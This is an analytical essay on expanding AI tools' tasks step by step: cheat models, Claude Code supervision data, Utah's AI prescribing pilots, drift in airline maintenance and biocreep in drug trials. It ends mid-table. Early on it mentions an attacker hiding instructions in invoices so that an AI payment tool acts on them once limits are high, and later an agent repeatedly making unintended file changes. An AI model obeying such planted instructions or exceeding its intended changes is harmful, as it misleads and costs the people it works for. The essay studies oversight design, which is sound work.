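All this depends on the cheat taking the first £1,000. A patient cheat would deliver the trial order and then keep the money for the large one. The importer would learn nothing from the trial and would lose £2,600 on average.

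Whether a dishonest supplier gains by waiting to cheat depends on how fast the orders grow. Suppose the first order is £1,000 and the supplier earns 20 percent on an order it fills. Suppose also that a cheat values a pound gained one order later at only 50p now, because it needs cash or fears that the deal will end. If the next order is £10,000, filling the first and stealing the second is worth £200 plus £5,000, compared with £1,000 for stealing the first. If the next order is only £1,500, waiting is worth £200 plus £750, so the cheat steals the first order and exposes itself. An importer that raises its orders by half each time exposes such cheats on the first order and still passes £10,000 on the seventh.

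Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Starting Small*, studied the same question with people playing a prisoners' dilemma twice. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They assume some people will cooperate on principle if they think the other player is likely enough to do the same. On that assumption, making the stakes larger in the second round, "but not too much larger", encourages cooperation.

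Watson's quick sorting also depends on the partners keeping to their plan. He contrasts it with the outcome under a strict rule about renegotiation, where partners can rewrite the schedule as they go. The example suggests why this matters, since a cheat who expects the importer to jump to £10,000 after one good delivery will make that delivery.

*Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models firms in rich countries that try out unfamiliar suppliers in poorer ones. It assumes that a supplier is reliable or unreliable by nature and stays that way as the stakes rise. This assumption fits an AI tool badly, though the tool is easier to judge than a supplier in one respect. A tool that misreads dates has no motive to hide this until a large invoice arrives, so its ordinary mistakes should show up early. But it may write excellent repair letters and get rent arrears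 wrong, so its performance on the first task may not predict its performance on the next. A trial is more informative the closer it is to the order the buyer eventually wants to place, and even for the firms in the model, a trial order of the wrong product would be a poor guide.

Rehberger's attacker does resemble the patient cheat. The attacker can hide instructions in an invoice and has good reason to wait until the payment limit is high enough to make this worthwhile. A clean record at £100 is therefore good evidence that the system reads dates correctly, but poor evidence that it will resist attacks.

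### How experienced users of Claude Code supervise it

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, provides some evidence on how people loosen their control of an AI agent when nobody sets them a schedule. Anthropic's researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions from the company's public programming interface and from Claude Code, its coding agent. They asked how much autonomy people give agents, how this changes with experience, which fields the agents act in, and how risky their actions are.

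By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can also let every action go through without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. Anthropic's researchers found that new users did this in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40 percent as users gained experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns (a turn is the agent's work on one instruction), while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent.

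Anthropic's reading is that users change how they supervise, from reviewing each action to letting Claude run and "intervening only when needed". This is close to what the argument for gradual trust predicts. People who know a tool well should be able to tell which moments need attention, much as an experienced manager stops reading every email a new colleague sends.

The longest sessions support the idea that trust is growing. In three months, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 at the 99.9th percentile, the threshold for the longest one in a thousand sessions. Because the rise was smooth across new model releases, Anthropic infers that better models are not the whole explanation and that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

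The same figures fit a less flattering explanation, that users are supervising less. Someone who no longer approves actions has few other ways to stop the agent than interrupting it, so interruptions could rise even if that person pays less attention. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent needs correcting more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the extra interruptions come during complex tasks, which fits either explanation. The most experienced users are also those who stayed, and people who got poor results early may have left. Anthropic concedes that part of the shift may be people adjusting the default settings to suit a preference for independence.

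Other industry data fit the less flattering account better. jellyfishresearch reports in *AI Agent Autonomy* that more than 80 percent of long-running turns had little supervision, and that agents under little supervision produced the most code on long tasks. The higher output gives users a reason to leave an agent alone, whether or not that is safe.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when customers feel comfortable letting it run, so a finding that users supervise differently suits it better than a finding that they supervise less. That is no reason to doubt the percentages, but an interruption rate doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users caught. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the mistakes that got through when users approved each action with those that got through when they didn't, on tasks of similar difficulty.

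We also can't tell from either figure why a particular user switched to full auto-approve. That person may have checked a few hundred actions and found them sound, or may have grown tired of the prompts. The second is easy to imagine, since Anthropic later reported that people spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code.

### Utah's thresholds for removing the doctor's approval

Utah has tried stating in advance how much checking each stage requires. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules so that a company can test an AI system under supervision. In October 2025 it signed a twelve-month agreement with Doctronic, a health company whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs.

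The patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The system compares the photograph with a national record of drugs dispensed by pharmacies. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

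The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) removes the doctor's check in stages. The state later approved a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne medicines without an earlier prescription from a doctor. The pilot's thresholds, reported in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), follow the same pattern.

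| What the doctor reviews | Doctronic: renewals of about 190 drugs | Nolla: eight acne medicines applied to the skin |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5–10 percent | At least 10 percent |

These numbers are how many cases a doctor must review. The Doctronic agreement also lists what the company must measure, including how often the reviewing doctor agrees with the AI, but it does not set a passing level of agreement. Read literally, it ends the first stage at patient 251 whatever the results for the first 250. The state closed this gap in an April 2026 letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), which requires Doctronic to show consistent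 safety in one phase before the next begins. The letter does not give a figure for consistent safety either.

Under the agreement's wording, the first 250 patients could all be renewing blood-pressure pills, and the system could then renew blood thinners on its own without a doctor ever having checked it on one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported, from an article in Politico, that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so that would mean reviewing more than 2,000 prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives 250 patients, as the agreement does.

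The early results show why such a stage is worth having. Before the pilot, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. In the first five months of live renewals, according to state data reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI sent the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who found it too cautious in about three in ten of them. The lower agreement rate does not mean the AI got worse, because the two studies measured different things, but the earlier study could not show the state how the AI would perform on live renewals.

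If the same rates held in the second stage, the AI would send out about 720 renewals for the 1,000 patients, and in about 65 of those cases a doctor would afterwards have wanted to know more. In the third stage, a doctor who read 5 to 10 percent of renewals would miss at least nine in ten such cases. Wanting more information does not mean the doctor found an error. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status report on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as carrying no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. But there is no pass mark, so nobody can say whether 91 percent is enough.

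The state has also used the doctor's review to justify other decisions. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. It refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full health record, which can include lab results that the dispensing record lacks. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to share the record, partly because a doctor already checked every renewal in the first phase and partly because the drug list leaves out the medicines for which such a record would matter most. The first reason will no longer apply once the doctor's check ends. Some reviewing doctors asked for the missing lab results.

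Still, refusing to widen the AI's remit has drawbacks too. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and many people in Utah have no regular doctor to renew a prescription. The office doesn't yet know whether the pilot reduces that harm. In its status report, it said it lacked robust evidence of any benefit because it had put off most of those measurements until later phases.

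So far the state has not let the pilot expand faster than its evidence justifies. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors still reviewed every order, although the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, still described a doctor approving every renewal. By then the original twelve-month agreement was nearly over, and Doctronic was still in the first stage.

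The pilot's scope has also narrowed. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, along with the rest of its class, and adding screening questions for three drugs that prevent clots. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from the list. The concerns about these drugs came from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards speaking in public, and the memorandum does not link them to data from the pilot. This fits Dekker's advice to listen to outsiders better than his view of each step as an experiment. The Inquirer notes that the pilot's five-member oversight board is made up of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

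Utah seems to have learned from the dispute. Nolla met with the licensing board before getting approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two other companies with newly approved pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy, need written approval before they reduce human oversight. Under that rule, oversight stays at its current level by default, as Barkett and colleagues want in any staged expansion.

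Some of the safeguards are still weak. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in JAMA Health Forum of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an AI system after its adoption without the scrutiny the original version received. The Doctronic agreement leaves room for something similar on the state's side. The office's director can amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the state's licensing division, and that plan contains the figures of 250 and 1,000 patients.

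### What a step needs in order to count as a test

The importer's trial order is useful only because a dishonest supplier might keep the money. Likewise, expanding an AI tool's tasks step by step earns trust only if each step could go badly and someone can see the bad result and act on it.

The small company could arrange this without much trouble. Suppose the manager wants to raise the limit for payments made without approval from £100 to £250. The manager first writes down that the limit will stay at £100 if the tool makes more than three errors in 400 payments. For two months, the clerk goes on approving payments between £100 and £250 and notes each one the tool got wrong. The clerk finds five errors, so the limit stays at £100. Going back is easy too, because the clerk never stopped approving these payments.

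The company would learn almost nothing if the manager raised the limit first and then waited two months to see whether anyone complained. A supplier who was paid twice might not mention it, and the clerk, who would have noticed, would no longer be checking. Keeping the clerk on the job would help little if the manager could not say how many errors would stop the limit from rising, because the manager would already have decided to raise it, whatever the clerk found.

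## The case that drift explains little

People who warn of drift and people who defend gradual trust disagree about the effects of small steps, but both think the steps matter. Sceptics doubt that they do. Some work in safety science and regard "drift" as a label people put on an accident after it has happened. Others could accept the label for an airline but still think it misdescribes how organizations hand work to AI tools.

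### Cases chosen after the accident

Investigators read fifteen years of Alaska Airlines' maintenance records because one of its aircraft had crashed. Anyone who works backwards from a stripped nut will find decisions that led towards it. Nobody investigates an airline this way if it made similar decisions and never crashed.

Dekker acknowledges this problem in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, warning that hindsight biases any attempt to reconstruct events that investigators almost never saw for themselves. In the 2004 paper, Dekker adds that the failings in the NTSB's report on Flight 261 are easy to find "once the rubble is strewn before one's feet".

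Dekker's own version of the story has the same weakness. He starts the growth of the end-play interval at 2,500 hours and counts the move to checking at every second C check as part of the drift. But the NTSB found that Alaska had checked end play at every second C check since the FAA first approved its MD-80 programme in 1985, so the first interval on record is 5,000 hours. The interval not quite doubled from there to 9,550 hours, whereas Dekker's starting point makes it nearly quadruple. He also leaves out the 1987 shortening of the greasing interval. The records fit a steady drift less neatly than his account suggests.

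Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study safety management, argue that a major accident should cast doubt on the theories behind an organization's safety work, but that people often explain it afterwards as fitting a theory they already held. The idea of drift is open to the same problem. A year without accidents fits it, because drift is supposed to go unnoticed, and a crash fits it too.

Stoop (2018), in *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct*, wants to abandon the idea of drift. He starts from the gap between work as imagined in the rules and work as people do it. In his view, saying that an organization drifted from one to the other assumes that somebody had already set a rational, optimal way of working and that others then violated it. He calls drift "a mystifying construct" that leaves out democratic participation, the principles of engineering design and people's economic reasons for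 optimizing.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Dekker, who insists that the decisions made sense to those who took them and puts scarcity and competition at the centre of his account. The complaint about design is harder to answer. Dekker himself mentions that the DC-8, an earlier airliner from the same manufacturer, had two jackscrews, while the MD-80 had one with a tube inside it as a backup. The NTSB listed the lack of a fail-safe mechanism against total thread loss as a contributing factor in the accident. An engineer could fairly say that much of the safety margin was lost in a single design decision, decades before Alaska Airlines extended any maintenance interval.

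The sceptics' best evidence comes from aircraft that did not crash. In February 2000 the FAA ordered jackscrew inspections on more than 1,100 US-registered MD-80-family aircraft. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* compared the results with the greasing intervals of the airlines willing to disclose their intervals.

| Airline | Flight hours between greasings | Aircraft of this family | Aircraft with reportable problems |
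|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne Express | 500 | 73 | 0 |
| American | 900 | not reported | 0 |
| Hawaiian | 1,000 | 15 | 3 |
| US Airways | 2,500 | 62 | 0 |
| Alaska | 2,500 | 34 | 6 |

Six of Alaska's aircraft had problems, which ranged from grit in the grease to failing the wear test. Five of the six failed that test. US Airways greased its aircraft just as rarely and reported no problems. If the six aircraft had been spread at random among the 96 that the two airlines flew, the chance of all six being Alaska's would have been about 1 in 700. Something other than the greasing interval must therefore explain the difference between the two fleets.

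An older survey also suggests that the greasing interval mattered less than it does in Dekker's story. In figures the manufacturer collected from operators in 1991, DC-9s averaged 1,329 hours between greasings and MD-80s only 804, but the nuts on the DC-9s wore slightly more slowly. These averages compare two different models, so they prove little by themselves. After the crash, the NTSB surveyed 13 US airlines and found that every operator of the newer MD-90 and 717 had been greasing at 3,600-hour intervals.

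A defender of drift can reply mainly that the NTSB blamed the long interval for making a missed greasing more dangerous, not for wearing out nuts by itself. If one proper greasing lasts about 2,550 hours, as Alaska's other aircraft suggest, mechanics on the 500-hour schedule would grease the nut five more times in that period. The threads would run dry only if all five jobs went wrong, whereas on the eight-month schedule one bad job is enough. If mechanics botched one job in twenty, each independently of the last, the threads would run dry after a good greasing one time in twenty on the eight-month schedule and one time in 3.2 million on the 500-hour schedule.

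On this reading, US Airways had no worn nuts because its mechanics greased them properly, and it had the same thin margin as Alaska. But it is doubtful that the greasing jobs would fail independently of one another. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a summary of the accident, notes that dry residue had plugged the grease passage. A plugged passage could spoil five jobs in a row as easily as one. Greasing more often would then have helped mainly by giving more mechanics the chance to notice the blockage.

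So the comparison supports only a weaker claim, that drift can reduce the number of mistakes an organization can absorb, but something else has to cause the mistakes. Two companies might both let an AI tool pay invoices under £250 without human review, and only the one with an out-of-date supplier list would lose money. The newspaper also did not report how US Airways had arrived at 2,500 hours. If it got there by small steps, the same drift was followed by a crash at one airline but not at the other.

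### Whether the original baseline was ever sound

Calling a change drift implies that the starting point was safe, which is only partly true of the jackscrew. When the DC-9 went into service in 1965, its manufacturer expected the assembly to last 30,000 hours and recommended no regular inspection for thread wear. By February 1967 operators had reported six assemblies whose nuts were wearing at 0.0056 to 0.0073 inch per 1,000 hours, compared with about 0.001 on the DC-8. The manufacturer then hardened the screw and devised the end-play check that mechanics could do on the aircraft. An airline that kept to the 1965 standard would not have measured the wear.

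The early greasing intervals were also meant to be temporary. According to The Seattle Times, manufacturers deliberately begin with a cautious schedule, which they and the airlines relax as they learn how parts wear. On this view, longer intervals are part of how the system is supposed to work, and Alaska attributed its own to "demonstrated reliability".

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, gives sceptics a more general reason to distrust a baseline. He examines the 1988 fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 and argues that not every failure implies an error somebody could have foreseen. He proposes a category called the epistemic accident, a failure that results from a reasonable but false belief about a machine. If a first approval rests on such a belief, going back to it does not make anyone safer.

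The baseline for AI tools also becomes outdated quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put this 50 percent time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In May 2026 it put the horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. A manager who drops a safeguard written for the older model may only be adjusting to a much more capable tool.

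Anthropic calls this lag the "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar case. Both companies, like Anthropic, sell AI.

METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the newer model's figure is only a lower bound. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A more basic problem for a letting agency is that a horizon at which the model fails half the time does not show whether it gets one rent letter in a hundred wrong, or one in a thousand. METR's tasks come mostly from software work and do not measure whether a tool will obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an invoice. A tool that can work longer by itself also does more between human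 checks.

Defenders of the drift account object that organizations lose a standard without replacing it. They can make this objection without claiming that the first standard was right. The reviewers who set the 3,600-hour greasing interval, for instance, never weighed the earlier figure. If they had weighed it and found it needlessly strict, the change would have been a revision rather than drift.

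Investigators can also judge a baseline without deferring to its age, as the NTSB did with the FAA's emergency rules. After the crash, the FAA ordered an end-play check every 2,000 hours, far more often than Alaska had ever done it. But on one Hawaiian Airlines DC-9, grit from blasting had got into the grease, and a nut had worn at about 0.015 inch per 1,000 hours. If a nut wearing that fast measured just inside the 0.040-inch limit, it would reach about 0.069 inch by the next check. If mechanics missed that check, it would reach about 0.099 inch by the one after, past the roughly 0.093 inch at which the threads begin to slip. The NTSB concluded that even the new interval might be too long.

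That calculation depends on how the part fails and how often people miss a check, not on the history of the interval. Few organizations could do the same for an AI tool, because they don't know how fast its errors turn into harm, but they can find out how many errors the new model makes. The small company could have its clerk approve every payment again for a month after the vendor replaces the model. If the clerk finds nothing to correct in several hundred payments, the old rule was probably stricter than the new model needs, at least for ordinary mistakes.

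The sceptics are right that distance from the original baseline does not measure risk, because a change of model can make that baseline too strict or too lax.

### Permissions granted in one jump

People who hand work to AI agents often take a huge step on the first day, whereas Dekker writes that accidents are not preceded by "bizarrely huge steps away from the ruling norm". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic's study of its coding agent) and several recent studies of software developers give some idea of how this happens.

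In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of coding assistants and developers' attention to security, one participant was alarmed to realize during a coding session that his agent could run scripts on his computer. He had discovered an ability the agent already had, rather than extending its permissions step by step. Other participants restricted their agents, which is the opposite of drift. One took away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he did not intend. Another wrote a configuration file to constrain the agent before starting the task. They developed these habits without formal guidance from their organizations.

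Some organizations do write the first grant down. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which researchers use coding agents to run scientific computing jobs. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise alter the files that set its permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. The operators added these refinements while trying out the system. A theory of small steps explains little about this arrangement, which is a single broad grant with a few firm limits.

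Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Some set limits in advance, some watch the agent work and some review the result afterwards. How closely they check depends on trust, but also on time pressure, the importance of the task and what could go wrong. The same person may therefore check more on some days than on others, a less regular pattern than drift. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), another study of developers, found that the autonomy people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If that holds in an office, what a shared tool is allowed to do may change suddenly when a relaxed employee takes over from a cautious one.

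Small interview and survey studies of programmers can't establish how often organizations in general start with broad access. Usage logs cover far more people. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* interprets this increase as "a steady accumulation of trust".

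A sceptic would point out that new users already ran one session in five on full auto-approve, with no approvals at all. The smooth rise after that is also weaker evidence for small steps than it looks. Each session either uses full auto-approve or doesn't. Suppose 20 of 100 users turn it on from the start and one more turns it on for good every 35 sessions. The share rises evenly from 20 to 40 percent over 700 sessions, although no user increased their use gradually. The published percentages would look the same if individuals instead used the setting a little more often each month.

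A vendor can also make the leap for its customers by changing a default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in August 2026.

Drift explains almost nothing when access was too broad from the first day. Nobody moved away from an earlier standard, so the fault lies in the first approval, and calling it drift would hide that. Drift can still help explain later expansions, even large ones. Alaska Airlines doubled its greasing interval in one step in 1988, and the doubled interval became the ordinary practice from which the next extension started. Someone who turns off all approvals because the last fifty were fine is also acting on Dekker's two beliefs, by trusting a clean record and comparing the change only with yesterday's practice.

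Permissions are also only one part of a remit. A developer might give an agent full access on the first day and use it that month to rename variables. Six months later, the agent might be changing a live customer database with the same access. The tasks grew one at a time, but a study of permissions alone would record a single jump and miss this gradual expansion.

### Findings that would count against the sceptics

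None of these critics claims that practice stays within the rules. Stoop starts from the gap between rules and practice but rejects drift as the explanation. In the subtitle, Downer claims only that some accidents are unavoidable. People who call a baseline out of date still need a standard for calling the new practice acceptable.

Researchers could test the hindsight objection by choosing cases before knowing how they end. They could enrol a few hundred organizations as they adopt an AI tool, record each expansion of its tasks, and compare serious errors some years later. If organizations that judged each step only against previous practice did clearly worse than those that expanded the tool's tasks just as far after testing, hindsight could not explain the difference. For the jackscrew, the missing evidence is a comparison between the history of maintenance intervals at each airline the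 NTSB surveyed and the wear on its jackscrew nuts. A finding of no difference would seriously weaken Dekker's argument.

If the clerk approved every payment again after a model upgrade and caught about as many serious errors as in the first month, the claim about old baselines would be wrong for that tool. The old rule would still be up to date, however much the model's time horizon had changed. This test is weaker for rare harms, because an attack that occurs once in 10,000 invoices will probably not appear among a few hundred.

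Testing whether users jump to full auto-approve or reach it gradually would require following individual accounts over time instead of averaging across them. If most users exempted one kind of action and then another before reaching full auto-approve, the theory of small steps would describe them well. Anthropic could probably run this test with data it already holds, since it sorts its figures by how long people have used Claude Code. Changes in tasks would be harder to track than changes in settings, because someone would have to judge whether this month's work was riskier than last month's.

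## What each step is compared with

Two managers can agree on every fact about a step and still disagree about whether it was acceptable if one compares it with previous practice and the other with the original baseline. A tool can pass a fair test at every step and still end up far riskier than it was at the start, so testing each step separately, as defenders of gradual trust propose, does not fully answer the worry about drift.

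### Why small allowances add up

Let *r*₀ be the risk of harm per case under the original baseline, and *r*ₖ the risk after step *k*. An organization that looks only at previous practice approves step *k* when

*r*ₖ − *r*ₖ₋₁ ≤ *d*

where *d* is the largest rise it will accept in one step. Adding up *n* approved steps gives

*r*ₙ − *r*₀ ≤ *n* × *d*

The rule limits each step but not the total, which can keep growing as long as people keep proposing steps. If the organization instead requires *r*ₖ − *r*₀ ≤ *D* at every step, the total rise never exceeds *D*, however many steps there are.

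The full *n* × *d* is a worst case, reached only if every step uses up its allowance. Any step that lowers the risk reduces the total. But managers mostly propose steps that save time or money, so increases and decreases in risk are unlikely to balance out by themselves.

A moving reference is dangerous only because of the allowance, which lets each step be slightly less safe than the one before. Without it, the tenth practice would be at least as safe as the first, but small losses allowed at each step can add up. Still, organizations can hardly do without an allowance. They may reasonably accept a few more errors to save many hours of work, and nobody can show with a finite number of cases that two error rates are exactly equal.

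### A refunds assistant over ten steps

Suppose an online shop uses an AI tool to draft replies to customers who want refunds, and an employee reads and sends each one. In 2 of every 10,000 cases, the employee misses a harmful error, such as wrongly telling a customer that the deadline has passed. The shop then gives the tool more to do, one step at a time. It approves a step if the rate of harmful errors rises by no more than 20 percent over the practice just before it, and each of the next ten steps raises the rate by 20 percent.

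| Step | What changes | Harmful errors per 10,000 cases | Multiple of the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drafts replies, an employee sends them | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Also drafts replies about exchanges | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Reads customers' order histories | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Sends routine replies unread | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | Pays refunds up to £20 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | Pays refunds up to £50 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
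| 6 | Judges damage claims from photographs | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | Offers store credit | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 8 | Pays refunds up to £100 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 9 | Refuses claims, and an employee reads each refusal | 10.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 | An employee reads one refusal in ten | 12.4 | 6.2 |

The increases compound, as they did with the airline's greasing intervals. With a fixed allowance of 0.4 errors per step, 20 percent of the original 2, ten steps would have brought the rate to 6.

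A rule that the error rate may never exceed double the original baseline would stop the shop at step four, since 4.1 is over the limit of 4. To go further, the shop would first have to reduce errors, perhaps by having an employee read the routine replies again. Any later step that added errors would need a similar reduction to stay within the limit.

The choice of "double" is arbitrary, and the shop may have been needlessly strict when it began. If so, the manager can raise the limit to 8 and sign the change. In doing so, the manager decides how large the total increase may be, which nobody does when each step only has to stay within 20 percent of the last.

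The shop can't reliably detect the effect of a single step from its own figures. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases a month and investigates when a month brings six or more harmful errors. If errors occur independently, a tool that still made 2 per 10,000 cases would reach six in under 2 percent of months. After one step, at 2.4 per 10,000, it would reach six in under 4 percent. A step that doubled the rate to 4 would go unnoticed in nearly four months out of five. After all ten steps, the tool would reach six errors in about 98 percent of months.

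To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the move from 2 to 2.4 with a conventional statistical test, the shop would need about 2.2 million cases before the step and as many after it, or eighteen years of business on each side. To detect the move from 2 to 12.4, it would need a month or two on each side. The required number of cases falls roughly with the square of the difference, so the whole change is far easier to detect than any single step.

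A manager who reports each month that errors have not noticeably risen is therefore telling the truth. To see the total increase, someone has to compare this month's count with the first month's, and the shop has to have kept that first count.

The rate also understates the harm, because a harmful error at the start was a misleading sentence, while at step ten it may mean that a customer never gets a £100 refund. If the average cost of an error rose from £10 to £30 over the ten steps, the loss per 10,000 cases would rise from £20 to about £370.

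### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call the same problem biocreep. When an effective drug already exists, it is usually unethical to give patients with a serious illness a placebo, so researchers test a new drug against the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Doctors may accept a slightly weaker drug because it has milder side effects or is easier to take. If that drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the next drug can be worse than it by up to the same margin. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive trials in which each drug is only a little worse than the one before, but the drugs are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent less effective than the original treatment.

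*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of eleven trials to estimate how often this would happen. Each trial had 500 patients on each treatment. The first tested a drug against a placebo, and patients on the placebo suffered the event under study, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. Each of the next ten trials tested a new drug against whichever approved drug seemed most effective so far. The new drug passed if the trial showed, with the usual statistical confidence, that it kept at least half of that drug's benefit. The simulation included 1,000 chains for each combination of settings. The outcome was the number of chains that approved an ineffective drug, defined as one for which the event rate on placebo was at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug.

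When each drug worked equally well in every trial, biocreep was rare. In most settings, under 2 percent of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and the highest figure was 6 percent. The standard's effectiveness mostly fluctuated instead of declining, because some new drugs were better than the old ones. This supports the defenders of small steps. Biocreep was about as rare when the researchers instead chose as the standard whichever approved drug gave an ineffective new drug the best chance of passing.

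The results changed when the drugs' effect was not constant. In one version, every drug worked only in some patients, and their share of enrollment fell from 95 percent in the first trial to 45 percent in the last. Ineffective drugs then got through in up to 16.3 percent of chains, and drugs worse than a placebo in up to 4.9 percent. Larger trials helped less than before. With five times as many recorded events, ineffective drugs still got through in up to 10.2 percent of chains. When the researchers also ignored the uncertainty in the estimate of the old drug's benefit, the figure reached 48 percent.

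The refunds shop faces a similar change in conditions. It may have measured the error rate for step five in a quiet spring and then compared step six with that figure in January, when customers are returning Christmas presents and more of them are trying to cheat. The spring figure no longer shows how step five would perform.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson also compared the chains that went wrong with the rest. In one setting, 19 of 1,000 chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug. The opening trials in those chains overestimated the original drug's benefit more than the others did, with an average estimate of 0.66 on a logarithmic scale against 0.55, when the true value was about 0.4. Later drugs had to keep half of an estimated benefit that was partly luck, so the error carried through to later comparisons.

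An error in the starting figure would also distort the shop's "double the original baseline" rule. A tool that averages 2 errors per 10,000 cases will make four or more in about one of every seven months of 10,000 cases. A shop that started with such a month would set its limit at 8 or higher, and the rule would not stop anything before step eight. About equally often, the month would have no errors and the limit would be zero. A year's count, with around 24 errors, gives a much steadier starting point.

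The comparison is also distorted when people don't stick to the arrangement under test. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* notes that if a tenth of patients in a trial switch to the other treatment, the groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting the new treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to 8 or even 10 percent. The same could happen at the shop if several employees keep reading the "unread" replies during a trial month, which would make removing the check look less harmful than it is.

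Evidence from real trials is indirect. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected 174 non-inferiority trials and simulated each one 10,000 times with its actual margin and size. They assumed that 69 percent of new treatments entering such trials are at least slightly worse than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56 percent chance of being worse. When they assumed instead that half of new treatments are worse, about 36 percent of those that passed were worse. The margins therefore filter out some inferior treatments but not most, and how many get through depends heavily on which treatments people propose. Neither simulation shows that patients now get worse drugs than a generation ago.

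Doctors still take the risk seriously. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the older drug's placebo trials, not only on its result in the latest comparison.

### Comparing an update with the first version, the last one or all of them

The same problem arises in medical software, which is closer to AI tools than drugs are because manufacturers can change a program much more often. In 2019 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, proposed letting manufacturers update approved AI software under rules agreed in advance. It did not specify what each update would have to beat. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several possible requirements for a program that classifies patients as sick or healthy.

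They judged it by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update passed if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure declined, so the program slowly got worse on both. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

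| What each update had to match | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then swing |
|---|---|---|
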